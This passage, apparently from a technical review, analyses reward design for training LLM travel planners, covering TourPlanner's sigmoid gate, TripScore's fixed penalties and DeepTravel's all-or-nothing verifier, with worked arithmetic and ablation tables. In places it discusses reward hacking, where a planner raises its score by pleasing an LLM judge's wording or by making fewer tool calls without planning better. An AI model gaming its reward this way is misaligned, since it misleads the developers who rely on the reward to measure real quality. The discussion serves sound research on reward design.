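A plan gets the full point if its distances are at most 0.8 times the human ones. It scores 0.82 if they are equal, 0.50 if they are 1.5 times as long and 0.30 if they are twice as long.

The last score comes from a preference model, a small language model that rates how well an itinerary fits a request. Its raw output is typically about 10 for a good match and −10 for a bad one. The formula S_model = tanh(output/6) maps this output to the range from −1 to 1, so those typical values become about 0.93 and −0.93. This score has the widest range of the three, covering 2 of the 4 points the soft reward can span.

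It is also the least reliable of the three. Shen and colleagues devised the training method, which uses pairs of human itineraries. In each pair, the preferred itinerary is the one the request was based on, and the rejected one belongs to a similar request with the same cities and trip length. The model therefore learns to match itineraries to requests, but its training data include no clumsy machine-written plans. Shen and colleagues compared its rankings with their own manual ranking of 100 machine-written plans. About four in ten of the plans it favoured were wrong choices (a precision of 57.9%), and it missed almost half of the right ones (a recall of 52.4%). Wang and colleagues trained a model twice as large on the same data but do not report a similar comparison.

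The full reward multiplies the soft part by a gate α, which depends on the hard score:

$$R=R_{\text{hard}}+\alpha(\eta)\,R_{\text{soft}},\qquad \alpha(\eta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-28(\eta-0.75)}}$$

The gate is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It is half open at the threshold of 0.75, and its slope of 28 makes it open quickly around that point. Wang and colleagues compare the gate to a curriculum in which the refiner first learns to satisfy the hard constraints and then works on quality.

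### What the gate charges for a violation

With six binary checks, η can only be a multiple of one eighth, so the smooth curve produces only a few distinct values. The table shows the reward for plans that all have a soft score of 1.5 but fail different checks.

| Checks failed | η | Gate α | Reward by addition | Reward with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.999 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| One rationality check | 0.875 | 0.971 | 3.25 | 3.21 |
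| One feasibility check, or two rationality checks | 0.75 | 0.500 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| One of each, or three rationality checks | 0.625 | 0.029 | 2.75 | 1.29 |
| Both feasibility checks, or all four rationality checks | 0.5 | 0.001 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

The gate makes a large difference when a plan includes an invented hotel. Under addition, such a plan beats a feasible one if its soft score is more than 0.5 higher. Under the gate, it keeps only half of its soft score, so its reward cannot exceed 1.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 3. A feasible plan with a soft score of at least 1 earns at least 3, so the plan with the invented hotel cannot beat it.

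For a single repeated restaurant, however, the gate is still 97% open. If s is the soft score of a feasible plan and s′ that of a plan with one repetition, the repetition earns more when

$$1.75+0.971\,s' \;>\; 2+0.999\,s$$

For a feasible plan with a soft score of 1.5, this means a gain of 0.30. The required gain rises from 0.26 at a soft score of 0 to about a third of a point near the top of the scale. Under plain addition, it is 0.25, by the trade-off condition for weighted sums. With Wang and colleagues' settings, the gate therefore does not put feasibility strictly first. For a first rationality violation, it is close to an additive reward with a slightly higher hard weight.

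A gain of that size is possible. Suppose a feasible plan scores 0.8 on budget and 0.9 on preference and has a route twice as long as the human one, for a soft score of 2.0. Eating a second time at a restaurant near the sights might cut the route to 1.3 times the human length, which would add 0.31 to the route score. The plan with the repeated restaurant would then score higher than the feasible plan under addition, 4.06 to 4.00, but slightly lower under the gate, 3.99 to 4.00. If the repeat cut the route to 1.2 times the human length, that plan would score higher under both.

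Even a small difference in reward has a large effect on training. Wang and colleagues use Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that limits each update according to the change in probability of the whole answer instead of each token. Like GRPO, GSPO rescales rewards within each group, which here contains eight answers. If a plan with a repeated restaurant scores slightly higher than seven identical feasible plans, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38.

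A different threshold and slope would have enforced the order much more strictly. With a threshold of 0.9375, halfway between the scores for no violations and one violation, and a slope of 112, the gate would be 99.9% open for a feasible plan and 0.1% open after any violation. A plan with one repetition could then earn at most 1.753. Any feasible plan with a soft score above about −0.25 would beat it, and the budget score alone would normally keep a plan above that level. Wang and colleagues report results for only one threshold and slope.

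### The ablation

To test the gate, Wang and colleagues gave the same draft itineraries to three versions of the refiner: one trained with the gated reward, one trained with the plain sum R_hard + R_soft, and one without reinforcement learning. The table also shows the drafts before refinement.

| Version | All feasibility checks passed (%) | All rationality checks passed (%) | Route ratio (lower is better) | Final pass (%) | Wins over human plans (%) |
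|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrefined drafts | 100.0 | 89.4 | 2.21 | 55.4 | 24.1 |
| Untrained refiner | 93.4 | 81.3 | 2.59 | 47.1 | 29.0 |
| Additive training | 99.1 | 67.9 | 1.91 | 47.5 | 29.3 |
| Gated training | 100.0 | 88.7 | 2.15 | 56.1 | 30.2 |

The route ratio is a plan's average distance between stops divided by the human plan's. For the last column, the language model Gemini 3 Pro compares each plan with the human one.

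As expected from the arithmetic, additive training shortened routes but made plans less rational. Compared with the untrained refiner, it cut the route ratio from 2.59 to 1.91, the best in the table, but the share of plans passing every rationality check fell from 81.3% to 67.9%. Gated training improved both figures over the untrained refiner, although its routes were longer than with additive training. Its final pass rate was 8.6 points higher than with additive training.

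The gain over the unrefined drafts is much smaller. Gated refinement raised the final pass rate from 55.4% to 56.1%, or about five requests out of 703, and slightly lowered the share passing every rationality check. Drafts written by DeepSeek-R1 reached 55.8% without any refinement. On feasibility, the gate mainly kept refinement from making the drafts worse. An untrained refiner broke sound plans, which lowered the final pass rate. Additive training left the rate about as low, and gated training brought it back to roughly the drafts' level.

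The final pass rate also mixes hard and soft constraints. Wang and colleagues count a plan as passing only if it meets all the feasibility and rationality checks and its route is at most 1.5 times as long as the human one. Among plans that passed the rationality checks, about 70% from the additive version also met the route limit, compared with 63% from the gated version. This narrowed the gated version's lead from 20.8 points on rationality to 8.6 on the final pass rate.

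Shen and colleagues' original definition has no route limit, so final pass rates from different papers are not comparable. Their step-by-step workflow reached 63.3% under that definition with GPT-4o mini. The nearest comparable figure for the gated refiner is 88.7%, the share of plans that passed every check except the route limit. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the same workflow reached 14.1% with GPT-4o. Feasibility can also improve without training. On TravelPlanner, *TriFlow* (2025), a system that checks its plans with a validator while building them, raised the final pass rate from near zero to over 80% under demanding conditions.

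The win rate against human plans provides little evidence about the gate. It rose from 24.1% to 29.0% when an untrained refiner rewrote the drafts, and gated training added only 1.2 points. Part of the initial rise may come from better prose, because the judge reads the whole text, although it is instructed to focus on the schedule. In the Xi'an example, the draft describes the Shaanxi History Museum in a few disjointed phrases, while the refined version has a polished paragraph about the museum's 370,000 relics.

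Shen and colleagues count a win only if the plan also passes the feasibility and rationality checks. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they kept this condition. If they did, the comparison may even favour addition on quality, since 43% of the additive version's passing plans beat the human plan, against 34% of the gated version's. Selection could explain some of that difference, because the additive version may have passed mainly on easier requests, where a good plan is also easier to write. But the difference is consistent with the shorter routes, and additive training may have produced fewer feasible plans, but better ones on average.

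### A budget limit outside the gate

The test also requires the plan to stay within the traveller's budget and its restaurants to fall within the requested price range. The gate protects neither requirement. Budget is a soft score in training, and meal prices do not appear in the reward formulas. Neither check is easy to pass. In Shen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o stayed within budget in 76.8% of plans and within the meal price range in only 44.0%.

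For the Xi'an trip, totals of ¥4,050 and ¥4,150 both get a budget score of 0.99, but the second fails the test. The score also rewards spending right up to the limit, so a refiner that adds up prices imperfectly will sometimes exceed it. Gating the soft reward doesn't help, because overspending doesn't affect η.

Other parts of the system treat the budget differently. The refiner's instructions list it among the "hard constraints", while the judge's instructions tell it to look favourably on slightly higher costs if they buy better experiences. Shen and colleagues defend some flexibility because a plan slightly over budget can still be good, which is a reasonable case for a soft budget. But a test that fails every plan over budget measures a requirement that the reward did not train the planner to meet.

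This mismatch makes the ablation harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues do not report how many rationality failures came from each check. If the additive version mostly repeated restaurants or visited museums after closing time, the gate addresses the problem directly. If it mostly went over budget, the gate's formula does not obviously explain the improvement, since a plan that passes the six training checks gets practically the same budget score under both rewards.

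The size of the difference, 20.8 points, is also surprising, because the reward formula alone does not obviously account for it. The additive version failed 8.2% of individual rationality checks and at least one check in 32.1% of plans. TourPlanner requires a plan to satisfy "all five" rationality criteria but names six. Depending on which number is right, a failing plan failed 1.3 or 1.5 checks on average, so about half or more of the failing plans must have failed only one. The gated version's failing plans have the same average. The two rewards differ least for a single rationality failure, where the required gain is about 0.3 instead of 0.25. Normalisation can magnify small differences in reward, however, and the gate's larger penalty for a second failure may have mattered earlier in training.

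A curriculum doesn't explain it well either. Before any reinforcement learning, 93.4% of the refiner's test plans passed all the feasibility checks and 81.3% passed all the rationality checks, so at least 74.7% passed both. If the training requests were similar to the test requests, the gate was almost fully open for most plans from the start.

### Sampling error and single runs

With 703 test requests, chance alone moves a pass rate by a couple of points. The standard error of a rate p measured on n requests is

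$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a final pass rate of 56.1%, this gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. Both versions answered the same requests, which usually makes a comparison more precise. If they had answered separate sets, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points, and a 95% interval for the 8.6-point gain would run from about 3 to 14 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a difference on shared questions is often close to that of a single score. By that rule of thumb, the interval narrows to about 5 to 12 points.

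| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error, separate requests | Standard error, shared requests (rule of thumb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality, gated against additive | 20.8 | 2.1 | 1.2–1.8 |
| Final pass, gated against additive | 8.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Final pass, gated against unrefined | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Wins, gated against additive | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Wins, gated against unrefined | 6.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

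The differences in rationality and final pass between gating and addition are too large to attribute to the choice of test requests. The 0.9-point difference in wins and the 0.7-point gain in final pass over the drafts could easily be chance.

These errors apply to the particular refiners that Wang and colleagues trained. Training the same model again with a different random seed could produce a better or worse refiner, and they report no repeated runs. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues, 2026) reports three runs per version of a model trained to write programs that solve a selection problem. With the main reward, the share of feasible solutions had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across runs. Changing one detail of how the reward scaled the quality score lowered the average from 97.8% to 70.4% and raised the standard deviation to 24.4 points. If additive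 training of the travel refiner were that unstable, a single run could be 20 points above or below its average. Two or three further runs of each version would show whether it is.

### The missing comparisons

Plain addition with equal weights is a weak baseline because its hard weight is low relative to the range of the soft scores. Multiplying the hard reward by 1.2 would raise the penalty for a repeated restaurant from 0.25 to 0.30, about the same as under the gate, and doubling the hard reward would raise it to 0.50. The ablation doesn't include a reweighted sum, so it can't show whether the refiner needed a gate or just a larger penalty for violations.

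Wang and colleagues also did not test a Lagrange multiplier, which would have adjusted the penalty during training. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* compares these alternatives on driving plans.

TourPlanner also doesn't compare its smooth gate with a strict one. The usual objection to a strict gate is that it gives no learning signal when every attempt fails. For this reason, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends strict gates for models that already succeed sometimes and advises against them at a cold start. The travel refiner was far from a cold start. If about three quarters of its plans were feasible, nearly every group of eight would contain a feasible one. TourPlanner's hard reward would also still give partial credit for each check, even if the gate on the soft reward were strict.

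Massoudi and colleagues compared a strict gate with a graded penalty. In their task, a program picks items whose value depends on which others are picked, subject to rules such as prerequisites and pairs that cannot go together. The strict version gave no reward for quality if the solution broke any rule. The graded version subtracted a fixed penalty from the quality score for each violation, down to a minimum of zero. The rest of the training was the same. Across three runs each, the strict version produced feasible solutions 97.8% of the time and the graded version 57.4%. The graded version's most common failure was breaking prerequisites.

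The model still received enough feedback under the strict gate there. Of 1,284 groups of 64 answers, 86% contained at least one feasible solution, and the average number of feasible answers per group rose from 23 early in training to 51 late. The travel refiner started from a higher feasibility rate, which suggests that a strict gate would have been practical for it too. The evidence is indirect, because the graded version subtracts penalties instead of using a sigmoid, and programs for a selection problem differ greatly from itineraries. In mathematics, *H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) also found a strict gate ahead of a softer one, 45.7% to 41.3%, but on a 46-problem test that difference amounts to two answers.

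Smooth gates have a clearer advantage when the main reward is continuous. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained models to give good answers without unnecessary length. When the main reward was a continuous rating, multiplying it by a length factor worked better than applying the length reward only above a threshold, which made training unstable and answers too short. When the main reward was yes-or-no, the two designs were mathematically equivalent. A rating has no natural point at which an answer becomes acceptable, so any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. TourPlanner's hard checks do have such a point because they test yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a restaurant appears twice in the itinerary.

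## TripScore: checks in strict order with small fixed penalties

Trip.com, an online travel agency, trains its planner with a reward that puts feasibility strictly first but limits the penalty for failing. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents this reward and a benchmark of 4,870 trip requests covering 897 cities. Most are synthetic and combine popular destinations and trip lengths from the company's logs with randomly chosen preferences. The test set has 1,000 synthetic requests and 219 real ones that users typed in their own words, such as one for a Harry Potter trail. The planner receives the relevant flights, hotels and attractions with each request, so it only has to arrange them.

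### Three levels of reward

A script first runs four format checks. The plan must follow the required structure, use only items from the supplied data, copy names and times correctly, and match each description to the right attraction. An invented hotel is therefore a format failure. A plan that fails any of these checks gets −3, and the evaluation stops.

A plan with a correct format gets 1 point and goes on to six commonsense checks. It must be complete and in chronological order, keep each activity in the city where the traveller is, respect opening hours, schedule nothing during a journey, and connect the cities in a sensible sequence. Failing any of these costs 1 point, which brings the total to 0. Passing them all earns a second point, and only then does quality count:

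$$R=\begin{cases}-3 & \text{if the format fails}\\ 0 & \text{if the format passes but commonsense fails}\\ 2+w_3\,\bar S_{\text{soft}}+w_4\,\bar S_{\text{pref}} & \text{if both pass}\end{cases}$$

The first average, S̄_soft, covers seven measures of general quality, and S̄_pref covers the traveller's own preferences. Both run from 0 to 1.

Every feasible plan earns at least 2, so the reward ranks individual plans in lexicographic order. Unlike the strict gate described earlier, it also separates two kinds of failure, so a group without a feasible plan can still provide a training signal if some of its plans have the right format. The drawback is that training then reinforces a plan that may, for example, send the traveller to a closed museum. This should be uncommon, because the planners already averaged more than 1 point per plan before reinforcement learning began. A plan with a reward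 of 0 would usually fall below its group's mean.

Qu and colleagues keep the penalties small so that they don't dominate the reward and compress the differences in quality between plans, as the penalty of 10 did in the Myrtle Beach example. But a penalty of −3 still compresses them. With a soft weight of 1 and no preferences, Plans A and B would earn 2.4 and 2.6, and the two plans with the invented guesthouse would earn −3. The gap between the advantages of A and B would then be 0.07, which is closer to the 0.04 under the penalty of 10 than to the 0.27 under the strict gate. If the two bad plans had failed a commonsense check instead, they would earn 0 and the gap would be 0.16.

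As with the strict gate, some risky plans still increase the reward on average. If packing the day more tightly raises a plan's reward from 2.7 to 2.9, the average reward goes up as long as the planner arrives after closing time in less than about 7% of cases. For a format failure, which lowers the reward by 3 more points, the limit is about 3%.

### Fitting the weights to expert judgements

To set the weights, Qu and colleagues had three language models write plans for 3,000 requests and removed every infeasible plan. This left 1,468 pairs of feasible plans for the same request. They recruited 203 travel specialists and had three of them judge each pair, choosing one plan or rejecting both. The majority vote became the label. (The 2025 paper names GPT-4o as one of the three models. In a revised version, Qu and colleagues name GPT-5.4 instead but report identical counts, so one version must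 be wrong.)

They then searched a grid of possible weights for the combination θ that most often gave the higher reward to the plan the experts preferred:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\operatorname{sgn}\left(R(p_1^{(i)})-R(p_2^{(i)})\right)=y^{(i)}\right]$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two plans in pair i, and y is the experts' label. The search covered 13 numbers: seven soft weights, four preference weights and the two multipliers w₃ and w₄. It produced these soft weights:

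| Soft measure | Weight | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable hours of activity each day | 0.70 | Script |
| Few long hops between consecutive stops | 0.70 | Script |
| Same hotel throughout a stay in one city | 0.50 | Script |
| Good use of daytime | 0.40 | Script |
| No repeated attractions | 0.20 | Script |
| Variety of attractions | 0.20 | Language model |
| Famous landmarks | 0.10 | Language model |

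On pairs held out from the fitting, the reward agreed with the experts 60.75% of the time. Choosing between the two plans at random would agree at most half the time. Two experts agreed with each other on only 71.69% of pairs on average, and all three agreed on 59.00%. Language models that judged the plans directly did slightly worse than the reward. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro comparing plans side by side, agreed with the experts on 58.77% of pairs.

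Qu and colleagues also correct for the experts' inconsistency. They assume that each pair has one true answer, which an expert finds with probability r, and that mistaken experts pick one of the other two answers at random. From the agreement between experts, they calculate that r = 83.9% and estimate that the reward matches the true answer 69.5% of the time. But this calculation treats each label as one expert's opinion, when it is a majority vote of three. Under the same assumptions, a majority is right about 96% of the time, which lowers the estimate to about 62%. The assumption of a single true answer is also doubtful, since two experts may prefer different holidays.

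In Qu and colleagues' table of fitted weights, w₃ is 1.0 for all requests, while w₄ is 0.1 for synthetic requests and 1.4 for real ones. The maximum reward is therefore 3.1 for synthetic requests and 4.4 for real ones. The highest average they report among feasible plans, 3.88, is possible on real requests, although they also write that the weights sum to 1, which would cap the reward at 3.

On synthetic requests, however, four systems have averages between 3.25 and 3.60, above the maximum of 3.1. A misprint is unlikely, because these figures fit the overall rewards in the same table. If f is the share of plans that pass the format checks, c is the share of those that also pass the commonsense checks, and m is the average reward among feasible plans, then

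$$\bar R=-3(1-f)+f\,c\,m$$

For the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, f = 0.2714, c = 0.9498 and m = 3.39 give −1.31, the average that Qu and colleagues report. The published weights can't have produced these scores.

The value of w₄ is 0.1 for synthetic requests and 1.4 for real ones, the two ends of the range searched. The low value suggests that experts paid little attention to the preferences randomly attached to the synthetic requests. For real requests, w₄ multiplies a language model's rating of how well the plan does what the user asked, and the best value might be above 1.4.

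### What the sensitivity test covers

Qu and colleagues report that their results are stable across a broad range of penalties and weights, and conclude that the penalties do not dominate. They tested this by multiplying both w₃ and w₄ by the same factor (0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2), and by normalising and smoothing the weights within the soft and preference groups. Agreement with the experts on validation pairs stayed between 58.47% and 61.32%.

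The test did not vary the −3 penalty for a format failure or the −1 penalty for a commonsense failure, and it could not have evaluated them. Both plans in every pair were feasible, so changing −3 to −100 would leave every comparison the same.

Multiplying w₃ and w₄ by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of two feasible plans either, since it scales all quality differences equally. Normalising the weights within a group has no effect because the formula already divides by their sum. Only the smoothing, which changes the weights relative to one another, could alter the ranking.

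The size of the penalties matters in training, so testing it would require training planners with penalties of different sizes and comparing their plans. Qu and colleagues trained with only one set of penalties and didn't train a planner on a plain weighted sum for comparison. Their results therefore show how well a planner can do with this reward, but not whether the strict order or the small penalties helped.

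### GRPO against imitation

Qu and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to imitate 2,094 feasible plans by a stronger model. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the supervised fine-tuned model wrote five plans for each training request and was then trained to imitate the one with the highest reward. GRPO also started from the supervised fine-tuned model, but used only synthetic requests, with a group of eight plans for each.

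The table gives the results on real requests. The commonsense column covers only plans that passed the format checks, so the share of feasible plans is the product of the first two columns.

| Model and training | Format passed (%) | Commonsense passed (%) | Feasible (%) | Score among feasible plans | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 39.7 | 56.3 | 22.4 | 3.61 | −1.00 |
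| 8B, supervised | 77.2 | 82.8 | 63.9 | 3.46 | 1.53 |
| 8B, rejection sampling | 82.2 | 81.1 | 66.7 | 3.53 | 1.82 |
| 8B, GRPO | 88.3 | 76.7 | 67.8 | 3.53 | 2.04 |
| 14B, untrained | 51.6 | 67.3 | 34.7 | 3.49 | −0.24 |
| 14B, supervised | 85.4 | 76.5 | 65.3 | 3.56 | 1.89 |
| 14B, rejection sampling | 84.0 | 77.7 | 65.3 | 3.52 | 1.82 |
| 14B, GRPO | 90.3 | 78.5 | 70.9 | 3.52 | 2.20 |

For the 8B model, GRPO raised the format pass rate by 11 points over supervised fine-tuning, but the commonsense pass rate fell by 6. Most of the plans that no longer failed on format failed on commonsense instead. As a share of all requests, format failures fell from 22.8% to 11.7% while commonsense failures rose from 13.2% to 20.6%, so feasible plans rose by only 4 points. The planner may have improved mainly on difficult requests, where a correctly formatted plan is still likely to conflict with opening hours.

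The average reward makes this improvement look larger. A plan that goes from a format failure to a commonsense failure gains 3 points, although the traveller still can't use it. Based on the formula for the average reward, about two thirds of GRPO's gain in that score over supervised fine-tuning came from fewer plans getting −3, and the rest from more or better feasible plans.

GRPO produced a feasible plan for more of the 219 real requests than rejection sampling did, about two more with the 8B model and about twelve more with the 14B model. The standard error of each feasibility rate is about 3 points, so even the larger difference, 5.6 points, could be due to chance. On synthetic requests, GRPO was slightly behind rejection sampling with the 8B model (68.1% feasible against 69.8%) and slightly ahead with the 14B model (80.3% against 79.2%). Each figure comes from a single training run.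 Supervised fine-tuning made a much larger difference, nearly tripling the 8B model's share of feasible plans on real requests.

Trip.com has since put the 14B model trained with GRPO into service. Qu and colleagues report in the revised paper that users accepted 16.1% of its plans in a trial covering about 539,000 itineraries, against 7.35% for the commercial language model it replaced. The gain is large, but the trial compared two different models, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward and how much from fine-tuning on travel plans.

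### Scores among feasible plans

The average reward mixes feasibility and quality, so Qu and colleagues also report the average reward for only the feasible plans, those that pass all ten checks. For the 8B model on real requests, this average was 3.53 with both rejection sampling and GRPO. They take this as a sign that GRPO improved feasibility without sacrificing quality.

Each model's average covers a different set of requests, so a better model can have a lower average. Suppose a benchmark has 60 short trips and 40 long ones. One model produces feasible plans only for the short trips, with an average score of 3.8. A second model averages 3.9 on the same short trips and also produces feasible plans for 20 of the long ones, with an average of 3.0. Its overall average is 3.68, lower than the first model's.

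On real requests, the untrained 8B model's feasible plans average 3.61, higher than those of any trained version, but only 22% of its plans are feasible. When the same model used HyperTree, a method that splits a trip into smaller tasks, the average rose to 3.80, but only ten of its 219 plans passed the checks. The requests behind those ten plans are probably not typical, since pass rates generally fell as trips grew from one day to five.

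A fairer comparison uses only requests for which both models produce a feasible plan. In the revised paper, Qu and colleagues compare each version of the 14B model with GPT-5.4 on such requests. Three experts choose the better plan, and only unanimous verdicts count. On real requests, the experts preferred GPT-5.4's plan to the untrained model's in 78.5% of cases. That share fell to 61.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 56.1% after rejection sampling and 51.3% after GRPO. The average score of feasible plans barely changed, from 3.49 for the untrained model to 3.56, 3.52 and 3.52 for the trained versions, in the same order. Training therefore seems to have improved plan quality in a way the averages didn't show, though the set of shared requests differs from one comparison to the next.

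### Leaving the language-model judge out of training

During GRPO, only the scripts scored the plans. Qu and colleagues left out the language model's ratings partly for speed and partly because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it. A planner trained on those ratings could learn to write descriptions that score well instead of choosing better attractions. Wording is less likely to affect a script that counts hotel changes, although a planner can still exploit gaps in the script's rules.

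This omission has little effect on synthetic requests, where the two model-judged soft measures, variety and famous landmarks, have a combined weight of 0.3 out of 2.8, or about 11% of the soft score. On real requests, a language model also rates how well the plan meets the user's request, for up to 1.4 points, which brings model-judged terms to about 63% of the points available for quality.

The rules alone are therefore a poor guide to quality on real requests. Qu and colleagues ranked their systems with the full reward and again with only the rules, using requests that each system and GPT-5.4 had both solved. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. τ was 0.85 on synthetic requests but −0.07 on real ones. Even so, the experts judged the planner more favourably on real requests after training. Learning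 to pace a day and keep stops close together may improve a plan whatever the user asked for, but this training doesn't reward the planner for following a theme the user requested, such as a Harry Potter trail.

### Disagreement over which constraints are hard

A plan that visits the same attraction twice can be feasible in TripScore but not in TravelPlanner or TourPlanner. Xie and colleagues made repetition a commonsense failure in TravelPlanner because people don't typically return to the same attraction. Wang and colleagues treat it as fundamental to feasibility in TourPlanner, whereas Qu and colleagues count it among constraints that are not strictly mandatory. The three also disagree on other constraints:

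| Constraint | TravelPlanner | TourPlanner's reward | TripScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels exist in the data | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| No repeated attraction | Hard | Hard | Soft |
| Budget | Hard | Soft | Soft, judged by hotel stars |
| Opening hours | Not checked | Hard | Hard |
| Time spent sightseeing | Not checked | Hard, for each attraction | Soft, for each day |

The choice has a large effect on the reward. In a TripScore itinerary with ten attractions, one repeat lowers the uniqueness score by 0.105. That score makes up 0.2/2.8 of the soft score, so the repeat lowers the soft score by only 0.0075 points. In the earlier TourPlanner example, one failed rationality check subtracted 0.29. TripScore can even reward repetition. If returning to a nearby park avoids one long trip across town, the route measure adds 0.025 points, more than three times the penalty for the repeat.

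Treating repetition as a soft constraint is reasonable, since a traveller can still use a plan that returns to the same beach. But a penalty of 0.0075 does little to discourage a second visit to the same museum. Moving a constraint from hard to soft also raises the reported share of feasible plans without changing the itineraries.

Even within one system, it can be unclear what counts as a violation. The instructions to Trip.com's planner allow it to suggest attractions from outside the supplied data if it leaves their ID blank, but the list of format checks counts any such attraction as a hallucination. If the script follows that list literally, the planner gets −3 for doing something its instructions allow.

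Treating every wish as a hard constraint can also leave the user without a plan. In the revised paper, Qu and colleagues tested a system that translates requests into logical conditions for a solver. One user planning a trip around Beijing had a meeting all day and wanted to rest on Thursday. The system required visits to attractions named "Meeting" and "Rest", found neither in the data and returned no plan. With GPT-5.4 as the translator, only 1.8% of the system's answers to real requests passed the format checks.

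## DeepTravel: an all-or-nothing reward in a deployed travel agent

DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, runs a travel assistant for business customers. *DeepTravel* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how its planner was trained. A plan earned a reward of 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise, with no partial credit and no quality score. The verifier that makes these checks is itself a language model, so a single mistaken verdict can flip the reward.

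### The agent and its training

The agent uses six tools: flight search, train search, hotel search, route planning, a search for places on a map, and web search. In one example, a user wants to travel from Suzhou to the Wuhan Conference Center on 26 June, arrive before 3 p.m. and stay near the river. The agent searches for direct trains and then for hotels. It recommends two trains, leaving at 06:54 and 08:06, and two hotels, one of them 233 metres from the riverside.

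Live travel data are poorly suited to training because prices and availability keep changing and the services limit how often a program can query them. Ning and colleagues therefore built a sandbox that stores the tools' responses in a database and refreshes it daily, so the agent can repeat a query against the same data. When they trained with the live services instead, tool calls failed more often and the reward did not clearly improve.

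DeepTravel first trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to imitate about 1,000 runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The verifier had removed the faulty runs. Reinforcement learning then used about 500 queries that people had double-checked, with eight plans per query.

### A verifier in two stages

The verifier first checks the final plan against the request to determine whether the plan is complete, reflects the main requirement, is logically sound, meets the user's other constraints and specific requirements, and includes a backup for emergencies. These criteria cover the order of events, the geography and what the user asked for. If the plan fails, its reward is 0 and the verifier skips the second check, which saves computation.

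The second check goes through the tool calls one by one. It asks whether each call was appropriate and whether the plan matches the response. A plan that lists a train missing from the search results should fail here. If V_plan is the first verdict and V_i is the verdict on tool call i, each either 0 or 1, the reward for a plan written after n calls is

$$r = V_{\text{plan}}\times V_1\times V_2\times\cdots\times V_n$$

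This is a strict gate, with no soft reward to distinguish between the plans that pass. A hotel 233 metres from the river earns the same reward as one 800 metres away if the verifier accepts both as near. Adding a judge's quality score might not help. *ArenaRL* (2026) reports that on open-ended tasks such as travel planning, a judge's scores for a group of answers are so close that noise hides the real differences. It ranks the answers in a tournament instead.

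The first check has six possible verdicts rather than a yes or no. They include "very satisfied", a variant of that verdict for plans that ignore unexpected situations, and "basically satisfied" for plans that miss some constraints or specific requirements. Ning and colleagues do not say which verdicts count as a pass. A plan that exceeds the budget can earn the full point if "basically satisfied" counts, while a sound plan without a backup earns nothing if only the top verdict does.

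The second check can also miss an invented detail, such as a hotel, if the agent never made the relevant search, because there are no results to compare it with. Each additional tool call also gives the verifier another chance to fail the plan, so the reward may favour an agent that searches less. Ning and colleagues monitor answer length and the number of turns, because unusually short answers and few turns often signal reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

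### Storing failed queries for later

A query provides no training signal when all eight plans fail. After supervised training, the 8-billion-parameter model passed about 12.5% of the hard offline queries. At that rate, at least a third of the eight-plan groups would contain only failures. The loss can be much greater, as in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), where sparse rewards left only about 6.5% of groups with a meaningful signal on a question-answering task with document retrieval.

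Ning and colleagues store each query that produced no successful plan and bring it back after a fixed number of training steps. They don't store the failed plans, so the updated model makes eight new attempts. If, for example, training on other queries has raised the model's chance of success on this one from 2% to 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 15% to 57%. If the model still has no chance of success, replaying the query wastes computation.

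DeepTravel also discards any group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 or less. With eight rewards of 0 or 1, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, so this rule removes only groups in which all eight attempts pass or all eight fail.

Other methods choose different queries to repeat. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) stores questions whose average reward is below a threshold, including those with some successes, and removes them once they reach it or to make room for newer ones. *Prompt replay* (2026) favours questions that the model answers correctly about half the time. At exactly 50%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong, so nearly every repeated question provides a signal, but the hardest questions get lower priority.

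A model can also learn from a group of answers that all failed. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which covers training for operations research, describes two ways. One replaces a failed answer with a stored correct answer to the same question, if one exists. The other compares the rewards with a fixed baseline of 0.1 instead of the group's mean, so an answer with a reward of 0 gets an advantage of −0.1. This makes every failed answer less probable but doesn't show the model what to write instead. Partial credit for individual checks, which Planner-R1 uses, would distinguish between the failures.

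### Replay and verifier ablations

Ning and colleagues trained several versions of the 8-billion-parameter planner. The first three columns below give the percentage of plans that passed the two-stage verifier. The last column gives the percentage that human annotators passed in a sample of 50.

| Version | Hard offline queries, no added constraints | Hard offline queries, added constraints | Queries from the app | Human verdict |
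|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 12.6 | 12.4 | 40.0 | 58 |
| Standard GRPO | 13.5 | 15.8 | 47.8 | 64 |
| DeepTravel without replay | 8.8 | 8.8 | 40.0 | 66 |
| DeepTravel without supervised start | 16.8 | 22.2 | 32.5 | 48 |
| DeepTravel without first check | 18.2 | 20.8 | 26.5 | 66 |
| DeepTravel without second check | 5.3 | 10.8 | 32.5 | 58 |
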